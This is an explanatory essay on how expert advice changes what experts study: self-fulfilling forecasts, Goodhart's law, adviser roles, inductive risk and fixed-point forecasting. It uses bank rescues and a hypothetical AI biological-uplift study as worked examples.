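# Researchers who advise decision-makers, and how their advice changes what they study

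## What is the feedback loop between expert advice and the thing studied?

A researcher who advises a decision-maker (a person or body, such as a government or company, with authority to act and responsibility for the result) usually advises on the same thing they study. Economists who study banks advise finance ministries on banking, and epidemiologists who model an epidemic tell ministers how to slow it. If the decision-maker follows the advice, the banks or the epidemic change, and the next study describes something the previous one helped to change. This is an example of reflexivity, the causal effect of a study, forecast, measure or piece of advice on the thing it is about. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces the idea to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence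 that conduct. Reflexivity now matters for AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and who advise some of the governments and companies that shape the technology.

Suppose an economist studies a bank's accounts and finds that it has too little capital to survive a bad year. The economist is an adviser, a researcher who answers a decision-maker's questions, often in confidence, but does not make the decision. The finance ministry asks about the bank, the economist answers that it will probably fail within twelve months, and the ministry arranges an emergency loan. The bank survives. A year later the economist updates the study with new data, which now include a bank that survived with very little capital. Unless the economist also records the loan, he or she will conclude that low capital is less dangerous than it first appeared, and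 the next warning will be milder than it should be.

In this loop, the study leads to advice, the advice leads to a decision, the decision changes the bank, and the changed bank produces new data for the study. The loan could as easily have had the opposite effect. If news of it had leaked, depositors might have guessed the reason and withdrawn their money faster than the bank could pay. The bank would then have failed, and the data would show a weak bank failing as the economist had warned. The economist's work and warning are the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because people respond differently, and the bank's accounts held no information about how they would respond.

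### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The field's founding example is a bank that fails because people expect it to. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told a parable about the Last National Bank, which was solvent in 1932. One Wednesday, depositors heard a rumour that it was insolvent. Those who believed the rumour queued for their cash, the queue alarmed others, and within two days the bank was insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. The prophet can then cite the collapse as proof, so the mistake persists in what Merton called a "reign of error". Astronomers do not have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

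Merton's definition is a little too narrow for advice because it covers only forecasts that are false at the start. The economist's bank was already likely to fail, and the leak made failure more likely. A more useful definition is that a forecast is self-fulfilling if people make the predicted outcome more likely by believing it or acting on it, whether or not it was false at the start. A forecast is self-defeating if they make the outcome less likely by doing so. Merton gave self-defeating forecasts only a footnote. The usual example comes from the philosopher Roger Buck, and Harel (2026) takes it up again in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, and the glut never comes. The ministry's loan defeated the forecast of a bank failure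 in the same way.

It is hard to tell a self-fulfilling forecast from one that was simply right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of a bank run. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, which makes others more likely to believe it and withdraw too, until the withdrawals bring the bank down. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread this sequence, taking their belief for a response to a weakness that was already there. This mistake is reasonable, since many banks do fail because they are insolvent. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to know whether the bank would have survived if depositors had thought it sound.

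Medical researchers can measure the effect of belief alone by giving patients an inert injection and telling them it is morphine. Economic historians can't rerun a bank failure to see whether depositors' beliefs caused it, so they work by elimination. They try to predict each failure from the bank's earlier finances and from outside shocks, and they treat a self-fulfilling run as plausible where the prediction fails. This test is rather weak, because a poor model of bank finances would leave the same failures unexplained.

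Merton had better evidence from trade unions. White trade unionists in the United States justified excluding Black workers from their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. But exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, and strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them. This comes close to testing what would have happened without the exclusion. Biggs still questions whether the stated belief in Merton's racial examples drove the behaviour or merely excused a hostility that would have produced it anyway. The same doubt applies to expert advice, because a ministry may cite a forecast to justify a decision it had already made, in which case the forecast did not cause the decision.

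### How strong the effect is

Philosophers of science once agreed to call a forecast reflexive only if the way it spread made it true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argued that this definition excludes nearly every interesting case. Kopec calls a forecast strongly reflexive if announcing it is enough to make a true forecast false or a false one true, and weakly reflexive if announcing it changes the probability of the predicted event.

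A prediction labelled weakly reflexive can still nearly decide an outcome. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten tosses favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Smith now needs all ten tosses, so Jones's chance rises to 1,023 in 1,024. The announcement still counts as only weakly reflexive, because luck could have produced the same winner with or without it.

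Kopec is mainly concerned with what a researcher can learn from the outcome about the theory behind the forecast. A standard way to weigh evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If a forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, the predicted event happens whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the event is no evidence either way. Weakly reflexive forecasts can affect the ratio in almost any way. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. The hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and the forecast is that X will win.

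| How voters respond to the forecast | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never hear it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X; C still tosses a coin | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for Y; otherwise they toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C vote for X if A does; otherwise they toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The announcement raises X's overall chance of winning in each of the last three rows. But X's victory is weaker evidence for the hypothesis in the first, evidence against it in the second, and stronger evidence for it in the third. Kopec concedes that the examples are highly unrealistic, but they show that researchers can't judge how far to trust a theory afterwards just from knowing that the forecast was reflexive. The economist whose bank collapsed after a leak also needs to know who withdrew their money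 and why.

Probability is not always a good measure of how strongly a theory fulfils itself, though. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, discusses 1981 experiments in which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested the theory that people will contribute nothing to a shared good if they can leave the cost to others. Most groups contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent. If learning the theory caused the difference, it moved the students' behaviour much closer to what the theory predicts. Yet it remains very improbable that every participant will give nothing, so by Kopec's measure the theory has hardly fulfilled itself. Lowe therefore measures the effect by how much better the world fits the theory than it would have without the theory's influence.

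This seems right for most expert work, which more often consists of models and general claims than single yes-or-no forecasts. But Lowe does not say how to quantify the fit, and the example of the students illustrates the claim better than it proves it. Some later studies suggest that economics training makes people more self-interested, while others suggest that self-interested people choose to study economics.

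*Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023) extends the idea from forecasts to measurement. People who know they are being measured may change what they do, or only what they report. Before the 2020 US census, Donald Trump spoke repeatedly of adding a citizenship question. According to Michelson, more than three times as many Hispanic residents did not complete the census as in 2010. Their ages and incomes were the same as before, but the census data were less complete. Similarly, a bank that expects an inspection can raise more capital, or it can hide its bad loans for a week.

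Michelson counts a study as reflexive only if it affects the people studied through their awareness of it. A researcher who counts cars at a junction and keeps treading on the traffic light's power cable changes the traffic, but the study is not reflexive because the drivers are not responding to the research. This condition suits surveys better than advice, because a ministry can follow advice to rescue a bank, and so change it, without the depositors ever learning that anybody studied it. Defining reflexivity as any causal effect of a study on its subject would include the bank rescue, but it would also include the cable. Michelson also thinks that almost all social science is reflexive to some degree and that the effects are often quite minor, which is a reason not to assume that every piece of advice has a large effect.

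### Four routes from the study to its subject

The simplest way for expert advice to change the thing studied is for people to hear it and adjust their behaviour. Voters, for example, may stay at home because a forecast has made an election look settled. Advice can also change what officials do. In March 2020, the British government abandoned its existing Covid-19 strategy and adopted almost all the measures that modellers at Imperial College London had recommended (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021, *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*).

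On the third route, a measure becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, as observing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The common form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. If a government restricted the sale of wedding rings to lower the birth rate, couples would soon marry without rings. If the finance ministry sets a legal minimum for the economist's favourite indicator of weak banks, banks will try to improve the indicator, and it may stop showing which of them are weak.

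Lastly, a model can affect what it describes when people use it as a tool, even if nobody issues a forecast or recommends a policy. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and in the 1970s economists produced a theory of what options should cost. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* that the theory came to fit prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange because the markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to spot mispriced contracts.

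A single piece of research can influence people by several routes at once. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the Imperial model influenced the government's scientific advisers, then ministers, and perhaps also people who saw its projections and reduced their contact with others. They regard the first two effects as well documented and the third as more speculative.

### Why an adviser's influence differs from an author's

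An economist who publishes a warning about a bank may reach a hundred thousand readers, but the warning has an effect only if enough of them act in the same way. If the economist instead warns a finance minister, the minister alone can lend to the bank, merge it with another or close it within days.

King and Mertens point out that a prediction has no effect until somebody treats it as credible, and they list reasons people do so that have little to do with evidence: the predictor's reputation, a situation that calls for deference, or a procedure designed to use predictions. An official advisory post can supply all three before the adviser says anything. Decision-makers can still reject the advice, as British ministers did in autumn 2020 when they refused the short lockdown their scientific advisers were urging.

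Confidential advice is also harder to study. Harel proposes detecting reflexivity by comparing a theory's record before and after people came to believe its predictions. A researcher can try this with a published wheat forecast, which has a date and a known audience. But outsiders may not know that a private briefing included a forecast, and they cannot tell a rescued bank from one that was never in danger.

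### Reflexivity and conflict of interest

The feedback loop doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A conflict of interest is a private or institutional stake that could bend an expert's judgement, whether or not it does. Reflexivity is the effect of the advice on the world, and it can be large even when the expert has no stake. In Kopec's version of the bank story, the economist has a worthless theory and nothing to gain, yet publishing the forecast destroys a healthy bank. Bias can also occur without reflexivity. Suppose the ministry's adviser owns shares in a rival bank and exaggerates the danger, but the minister finds the report unconvincing and files it away. The bank then carries on as before.

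Merely wanting one's advice to work is not a conflict of interest. The Imperial modellers hoped their projections would lead the government to prevent the worst outcomes they projected, and any adviser who warns of a disaster presumably hopes the warning will help avert it.

The two problems need different remedies. If the economist sells the shares, the ministry can trust the warning more, but the warning will still change the bank just as much. Keeping the advice secret may prevent a run, but it also prevents anyone outside the ministry from asking about the shares.

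They can still make each other worse. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signal, because a prediction that comes true gives nobody a reason to look for the mistake behind it. Their example is software that forecasts where crime will occur. Police send more patrols to the places it picks out, the patrols record more crime there, and the forecast looks accurate whether or not more crime took place. A biased adviser can benefit in the same way. If the minister believes the exaggerated report and the bank fails after depositors hear of it, the adviser will seem to have shown good judgement, and the ministry will probably ask the same person about the next bank.

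## What separates an independent expert from an adviser?

An independent expert chooses the question, may publish the answer, and does not depend on the body that will use it. An adviser gives up some of that freedom. For example, an economist whom a ministry regularly consults about weak banks is an adviser. An independent economist at a university may know just as much about those banks, and may even become the ministry's adviser a few years later. Some experts later make the decisions themselves, as when a prime minister appoints an economist to run the finance ministry. Five tests help to distinguish these positions.

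| Test | Independent expert | Adviser | Expert who becomes the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The researcher | The decision-maker | The expert, within the duties of the post |
| Who pays? | A body that will not use the answer | Usually the decision-maker | The organisation the expert helps to run |
| Who sees the answer first? | Colleagues, then the public | The decision-maker | The expert and anyone who shares the decision |
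| Who can stop publication? | Nobody but the researcher | Often the decision-maker | The expert or the organisation |
| Who answers for the result? | The researcher, for accuracy only | The adviser for the advice, the decision-maker for what follows | The expert, for both |

Few real posts fit one column exactly. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes the bargain that presidential adviser Vannevar Bush proposed for American science after the Second World War. The state would supply money and freedom, and scientists would supply discoveries and a trained workforce. In practice the money always came with conditions, and by Jasanoff's account these have multiplied since. A professor who studies banks on a finance ministry grant therefore passes some of the tests and partly fails the second.

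### One finding in three posts

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the researcher asks 100 people with no laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only a search engine. Biologists then judge 14 of the 50 plans written with the model to be workable, compared with 8 of the 50 written without it.

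At the university, the researcher chooses the question and a charitable foundation pays for the study. Colleagues read the draft before the paper comes out. The researcher may leave out details that would help an attacker, but nobody else orders the cuts. The company that built the model can publish a rebuttal but can't withdraw the paper. It still has power over the researcher, because it can refuse them special access to its next model.

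The researcher then moves to a government institute. A ministry wants to know whether a model due for release in six weeks adds to the danger that public websites already pose, and the company lends the institute a copy in confidence. The researcher can now find a problem before the public can exploit it, which was impossible at the university. But the ministry sees the answer first, and it or the company may be able to keep the report private. The researcher may also notice a danger that nobody asked about. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, complain that official advisory bodies are often not authorised to answer questions they have not been asked, even though politicians may have missed the problem or prefer to ignore it before an election.

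Finally, the researcher joins the company. At first the researcher still only advises, and a manager reads the results and decides what to do. That changes when the company gives the researcher authority to delay a release. The researcher must then weigh the 14 and the 8 alongside the model's benefits to customers and the consequences of falling behind a rival. If the researcher approves the release and somebody misuses the model, the researcher can't defend the decision just by saying that the study was accurate. The researcher also has a conflict of interest, because their salary, and perhaps some shares, depend on the company's sales.

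Each move gives the researcher more direct influence over the model being studied. A university paper changes the model only if the company reads it and responds. Inside the company, the researcher can have engineers add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, repeat the test a week later and find that the gap has gone. Outsiders may then never learn that the unfiltered model was dangerous, or that the released one seems safe because of the filter.

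### Who should decide what

In a 1963 essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three models of how experts and politicians can divide the work. In the decisionistic model, politicians choose the goals, and experts work out how to reach them. The choice of goals rests on values that no argument can settle, and experts therefore can't contribute to it. In the technocratic model, politicians have little to choose and mostly carry out what expert analysis shows to be necessary. Habermas criticised technocracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* defines as governance by scientific experts and bureaucracy.

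Habermas preferred a third model, the pragmatistic one, in which experts and politicians question each other. The reasoning, according to the lecture slides *Science for policy and the scientification of politics*, is that people's values guide which techniques get developed, but people hold on to those values only so far as they can connect them with techniques that exist or they can imagine.

The three models would handle the AI model's release differently. Under the decisionistic model, the minister says how much danger is tolerable and the institute reports whether the AI model exceeds it. Under the technocratic one, a test score above a fixed limit blocks the release and the minister merely signs the order. Under the pragmatistic one, the institute might tell the minister that a filter would stop most dangerous answers but would also block some questions from medical students. The minister,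 who had been thinking only about whether to allow the release, now has to consider how much inconvenience to students is acceptable. This seems closer to how good advice works, but it makes the first of the five tests harder to apply because the minister and the adviser have worked out the question together.

The American political scientist Roger Pielke offers a finer division of the expert's side. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles:

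- A pure scientist does research and prefers not to engage with decisions at all. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, since funders expect research to be useful.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from a decision-maker, such as whether the AI model helps amateurs.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, for example by campaigning against the release.
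- An honest broker sets out the options, and perhaps adds some. The model's owner could release it, delay it, filter it or offer it only to approved laboratories. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should.

Pielke regards open advocacy as essential to democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as a scientific finding. A researcher who says that "the science" forbids releasing the model is doing this, because a result of 14 workable plans against 8 can't settle how much risk a society should accept. Pielke also thinks committees are best suited to arbitration and honest brokering, since one person rarely knows all the relevant evidence or all the options.

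### Jasanoff's objection

Pielke's scheme assumes that people can tell a factual dispute from a dispute about values. In one of his thought experiments, people in an auditorium learn that a tornado is coming, and more information about its path will help them agree on what to do. If the same people are debating whether to allow abortion in their community, more information will not settle the disagreement. Jasanoff (2008) replied in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, that the line between the two kinds of dispute moves as knowledge grows. For instance, people once treated high carbon consumption as a lifestyle choice, but climate research has made it something that others may reasonably want to restrict.

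Jasanoff also denied that experts always help by offering more options. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research proposed that scientists be allowed to experiment on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, but not on older ones. By narrowing the options, the commission gave both scientists and the public a limit they could accept. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff argues more broadly that the boundary between science and policy is not fixed in advance and takes shape as experts give advice.

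This objection applies well to the AI example. The model's 12-point gap counts as dangerous if the institute defines "dangerous help" as raising amateurs' success rate by at least ten percentage points, but as safe if it sets the limit at 15. A later minister may mistake the limit for a scientific fact, although the institute chose it partly by judging how much danger people would tolerate.

But a negotiated boundary can still be useful. Countries negotiate their borders, and those borders still determine which courts hear a case. Jasanoff doesn't want to abolish the distinction either. The review ends by recommending that advisers act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and disclose the limits of what they know.

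Distinct roles also make it easier to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. After an earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors charged scientists who had taken part in an official risk meeting shortly before it. Brandmayr (2020) finds that scientists in such cases deny responsibility by separating themselves from policymaking, and that victims dispute the separation. Both sides then argue about the boundary after the disaster, when each has a strong interest in where it falls. A written agreement beforehand about who asks, who publishes and who decides would settle much of that argument, though not what counts as science. The five tests would help in the same way, because most of the answers can be found in a contract.

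### Do advisers have to make value judgements?

Even when roles are clear, an adviser may be unable to hand over the facts and leave every value judgement to the minister. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

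In the AI study, the group with the model did better by 14 plans to 8. If the model made no difference, a standard test suggests that chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time. Many fields call a result significant only when this figure is below 5 per cent, so the researcher would normally report no significant effect. That convention limits false alarms but makes the researcher more likely to miss a real danger. Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that any given test involves this trade-off. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error but cost more. By the figures Douglas cites, a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

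Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner's reasoning was sound but rejected the premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough to justify giving it to a pet monkey but not to a child, so no single verdict can suit both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can weigh it against what is at stake in their own case.

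Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the AI model really does help amateurs. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the model helps is greater than C/L. If L is 20 units, a short delay that costs 1 unit is worthwhile at any probability above 5 per cent, while a permanent ban that costs 19 units needs a probability above 95 per cent. A researcher who starts with no view about either group's success rate would conclude from the 14 and the 8 that the probability is about 92 per cent, without needing to know what either precaution costs. That probability justifies the delay but not the ban.

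Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 92 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 92 per cent, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his view bears no resemblance to the ordinary conception of science, since physics textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

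Douglas's objection is more practical, and I think more damaging, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report.

In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and got a different count each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

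A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer, which may expose the public to more of it. Counting them all as cancer may lead to needless rules for industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but at the two higher doses, which produced most of the doubtful growths, the livers showed visible signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received those doses.

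The same thing could happen in the AI study. Suppose the graders rejected four borderline plans from the group that used the model, and a more cautious team then accepts them. The score becomes 18 to 8, which is statistically significant, and the probability that the model helps rises from about 92 to about 99 per cent. That is enough to justify the ban. A minister who receives only the final figure can't tell that it depends on four plans. Not telling the graders which group wrote each plan might not prevent this if they can recognise the model's writing style.

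All of this can happen without a conflict of interest. A pathologist with no stake in dioxin still has to put each doubtful slide in one category or the other. But the sponsor matters to outsiders judging the result. Because the paper industry had asked for the 1990 review, which led Maine to relax its dioxin rules, outsiders could not easily tell whether the judgement was careful or just convenient for the industry.

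Jeffrey's advice still has some merit. In *Science-based policymaking*, Kurtulmus (2026) imagines a coastal city considering new sea defences. Climate scientists put the chance of a damaging rise in sea level at 15 per cent, and economists put the damage at $125 million. Both groups know that the citizens favour moderate caution, so each raises its figure by a fifth before reporting it. The city multiplies 18 per cent by $150 million and gets an expected loss of $27 million. This is more than 40 per cent above the $18.75 million implied by the original estimates, and more cautious than the citizens wanted. Kurtulmus concludes that advisory bodies should check how such choices combine. The city could also have added the caution itself, once, if both groups had reported their best estimates and the uncertainty around them.

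So Jeffrey seems right that, at the last step, an adviser should not decide for the minister how much evidence is enough. He is less convincing about the earlier steps. The AI researcher can report both 92 and 99 per cent and explain the four plans, but no report can list the effect of every choice in a study. Advisers must often simplify further, for instance by rating a model's risk as low, medium or high. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but still argues that science advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons. Rudner's remedy was for scientists to be precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves, and an adviser can do that for at least the few choices that would change the decision.

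### Trading independence for access

Researchers accept the limits of an advisory post because it gives them things they can't get elsewhere, such as confidential data, early warning of a decision and a chance to influence it. Berling and Bueger, in *Practical Reflexivity and Political Science*, describe the choice between autonomy and advising as a dilemma. Autonomy lets researchers choose questions and methods that officials dislike, but it can also leave their work with no effect on practice. In some fields, researchers barely have this choice. Governments employ virtually all the experts on nuclear weapons and space technology, according to Gottstein and Matz, who want scientific academies to set up committees of outsiders who know enough to check the official work.

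The exchange can happen gradually, through a series of reasonable requests. In *Advice or Advocacy* (2025), Paprica, Wodchis and McGrail describe asking 22 people at a 2018 Canadian health policy conference to judge a fictional researcher who had designed a programme to coordinate care for rural patients. The researcher first shows early findings to the health ministry, then, at its request, adapts the programme for diabetes and compares it with an American rival. The ministry pays for a trial, adopts the programme across rural Ontario, and asks the researcher to lead the evaluation.

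Participants rated each step on a six-point scale from objective advice to advocacy. Only 5 of the 22 put the first step on the advocacy side, but 16 of the 21 who rated the comparison with the American programme did so, as did 15 of the 20 who rated the final evaluation. Individual views varied widely, and one participant rated even the first presentation as almost complete advocacy. The sample was small, and the study measured how the researcher's conduct looked to others, not whether the advice was biased. Even so, the story combines both problems with expert advice. By the end, the researcher is evaluating a programme that exists across the province because of the researcher's own work, and the researcher's reputation depends on the result.

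Advisers do not fully regain their independence when they leave the post. They can choose new questions and find new funding, but may still have a duty to keep the ministry's secrets. For example, a university researcher who tested an unreleased AI model under a confidentiality agreement may have to stay silent about the evidence that would best support a public warning.

### Forecasts and intentions

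A sentence can also change meaning when its speaker moves to another post. If a university researcher says "this model will not be released before June", that is a forecast, based on evidence such as how long the company spent on its earlier models. The person who controls the release may instead be stating an intention, and the evidence for it is that person's own decision. Central banks' statements about future interest rates raise the same difficulty, because the banks set those rates themselves.

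If the model comes out in April, the university researcher made a mistake or was unlucky. The person in charge may have changed their mind, met an unexpected problem or never meant what they said. If the model isn't released until June, the researcher deserves some credit for judging the company correctly, but the person in charge has only kept their word. If kept promises counted as successful forecasts, decision-makers would look like excellent forecasters of anything they control.

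One way to tell a forecast from a statement of intention is to ask what would lead the speaker to withdraw it. A forecaster should withdraw a forecast after learning something new about the world, while someone stating an intention can withdraw it just by changing their mind. Many statements are a mixture. A company director who says that AI will do half of the firm's clerical work within two years is partly predicting what the technology will be able to do and partly announcing a plan to use it. Employees who hear only a prediction may prepare for something they think is inevitable, when they could have asked the director to choose differently.

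## Can a public forecast be correct if people act on it?

A forecaster who has no control over an outcome can still change it by publishing a forecast. In 1928, when many economists hoped to predict the course of the economy with new statistical methods, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this effect made accurate economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made the forecast wrong.

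Morgenstern, and later Merton, thought the problem affected predictions about society but not about nature. Harel makes a slightly different distinction, between things that act on beliefs, which in practice are mostly people, and things that do not.

A forecaster can try to allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose an economist privately thinks that a bank has a 60 per cent chance of failing. Publishing that figure would frighten the owners into adding capital, which would cut the risk to 30 per cent. But if the economist publishes 30 per cent instead, the owners will worry less and add less capital, and the risk will be 45 per cent. Each correction changes the reaction, so it seems the economist would have to keep correcting the forecast forever.

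### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore change nothing. They then asked when a public prediction could still come true.

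When people respond to a published forecast P, the outcome depends on P and can be written as R(P). The forecast is correct if P = R(P), and mathematicians call such a value of P a fixed point of R.

In the bank example, the response could be R(P) = 0.6 − 0.5P. The risk is 0.6 if the forecast causes no alarm, and it falls by half the figure the economist publishes. A forecast of 0.6 produces a risk of 0.3. To find the correct forecast, the economist solves P = 0.6 − 0.5P, which gives 1.5P = 0.6 and P = 0.4. If the economist publishes 0.4, the owners add just enough capital to bring the risk down to 0.4. One bank either fails or survives, so its outcome can't show whether the forecast was right. But if the economist publishes 0.4 for many similar banks, about 40 per cent of them will fail.

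Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one correct forecast exists if the response is bounded and continuous. Bounded means that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability does between 0 and 1. Continuous means that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome.

A square diagram illustrates Simon's argument, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The forecast and the outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome after people respond to each possible forecast. If the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast is correct even when people act on it. The same result holds for forecasts of several quantities at once, but the proof then needs Brouwer's fixed-point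 theorem, a result from topology.

The 1954 result does not depend on whether the endless corrections converge. In the bank example they happen to converge on 0.4, going from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125 and so on. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the result depended on this kind of convergence, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it.

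In a simple traffic example, drivers choose between roads A and B, and the more of them a forecaster expects on A, the more choose B. If the forecast share on A is P, the actual share is R(P) = 1 − P. A forecast that 60 per cent will take A sends 40 per cent there. If the forecaster corrects it to 40 per cent, 60 per cent take A, and further corrections alternate between the two figures indefinitely. But a forecast of 50 per cent is correct the first time, and the forecaster can find it before publishing by solving R(P) = P.

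The 1954 papers refuted Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, stress that they showed only that a correct public forecast was possible. Economists later built much more on them. John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, which followed the proofs, treats people's expectations as agreeing on average with the predictions of economic theory. By Polakow and colleagues' account, it assumed that reflexivity had no impact. Modigliani and Simon themselves took a negative view of rational expectations.

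### When the response jumps

The proof fails if the response jumps. Suppose the owners ignore the forecast, but a regulator rescues any bank whose published risk is 0.3 or more. Half of the banks fail without a rescue, and one in 20 fails despite a rescue. Any forecast below 0.3 is too low, because the regulator does nothing and the true risk is 0.5. Any forecast of 0.3 or more is too high, because the regulator steps in and the true risk is 0.05. No forecast is correct, because the curve on Simon's square jumps from above the diagonal to below it.

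The economist can avoid this problem by choosing at random between two forecasts, publishing 0.3 with probability 4/9 and a number just below it, such as 0.299, with probability 5/9. Out of 900 similar banks, about 400 get a forecast of 0.3 and a rescue, and 20 of them fail. The other 500 get 0.299 and no rescue, and 250 of them fail. In total, 270 of the 900 banks fail, or 30 per cent, which matches the average forecast almost exactly.

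But the forecasts are right only on average. Of the banks given a forecast of 0.3, 5 per cent failed, compared with 50 per cent of those given 0.299. The economist also left 500 banks without help to make the forecasts accurate. If the economist had published 0.3 for all 900, the forecast would have been six times too high, but only 45 banks would have failed.

Decision-makers often use thresholds like this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

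The long dispute over Simon's proof also centred on jumps. In *In short*, a letter to a British newspaper for universities, Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices at all, because they are discrete. A voter picks one candidate or another and can't move smoothly between them.

Barrow's objection is mathematically correct, but it barely weakens Simon's conclusion about large elections. In an electorate of 10,000, one voter who changes sides moves the result by a hundredth of a percentage point. As long as voters switch at different forecast values, the curve moves in tiny steps, and some forecast will be correct to within one step. The jump is large only if many people switch at the same value, for instance because every newspaper changes its headline when the forecast for a candidate passes 50 per cent. Polakow and colleagues cite the sociologist Richard Henshel,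 who doubted more generally that people react as smoothly as the proof requires. If they don't, the proof would rarely apply.

An adviser has more reason than a pollster to worry about jumps, because a single minister's decision can change the outcome a lot. The 1954 result is therefore least secure when an adviser gives a forecast to a decision-maker facing a yes-or-no choice.

### What the forecaster would have to know

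Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the bank's owners half believe the economist and react half as strongly. The response is then 0.6 − 0.25P, and the correct forecast is 0.48. An economist who assumed they would fully believe the forecast would publish 0.4, and half of the banks would fail.

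Morgenstern made a similar complaint in 1935 about economic theories that assumed perfect foresight. In the passages translated in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), he observed that everyone in such an economy would have to master economic theory, so the theories described "demigods" instead of ordinary people. The 1954 proof requires this mastery only of the forecaster, but that is still a lot to require.

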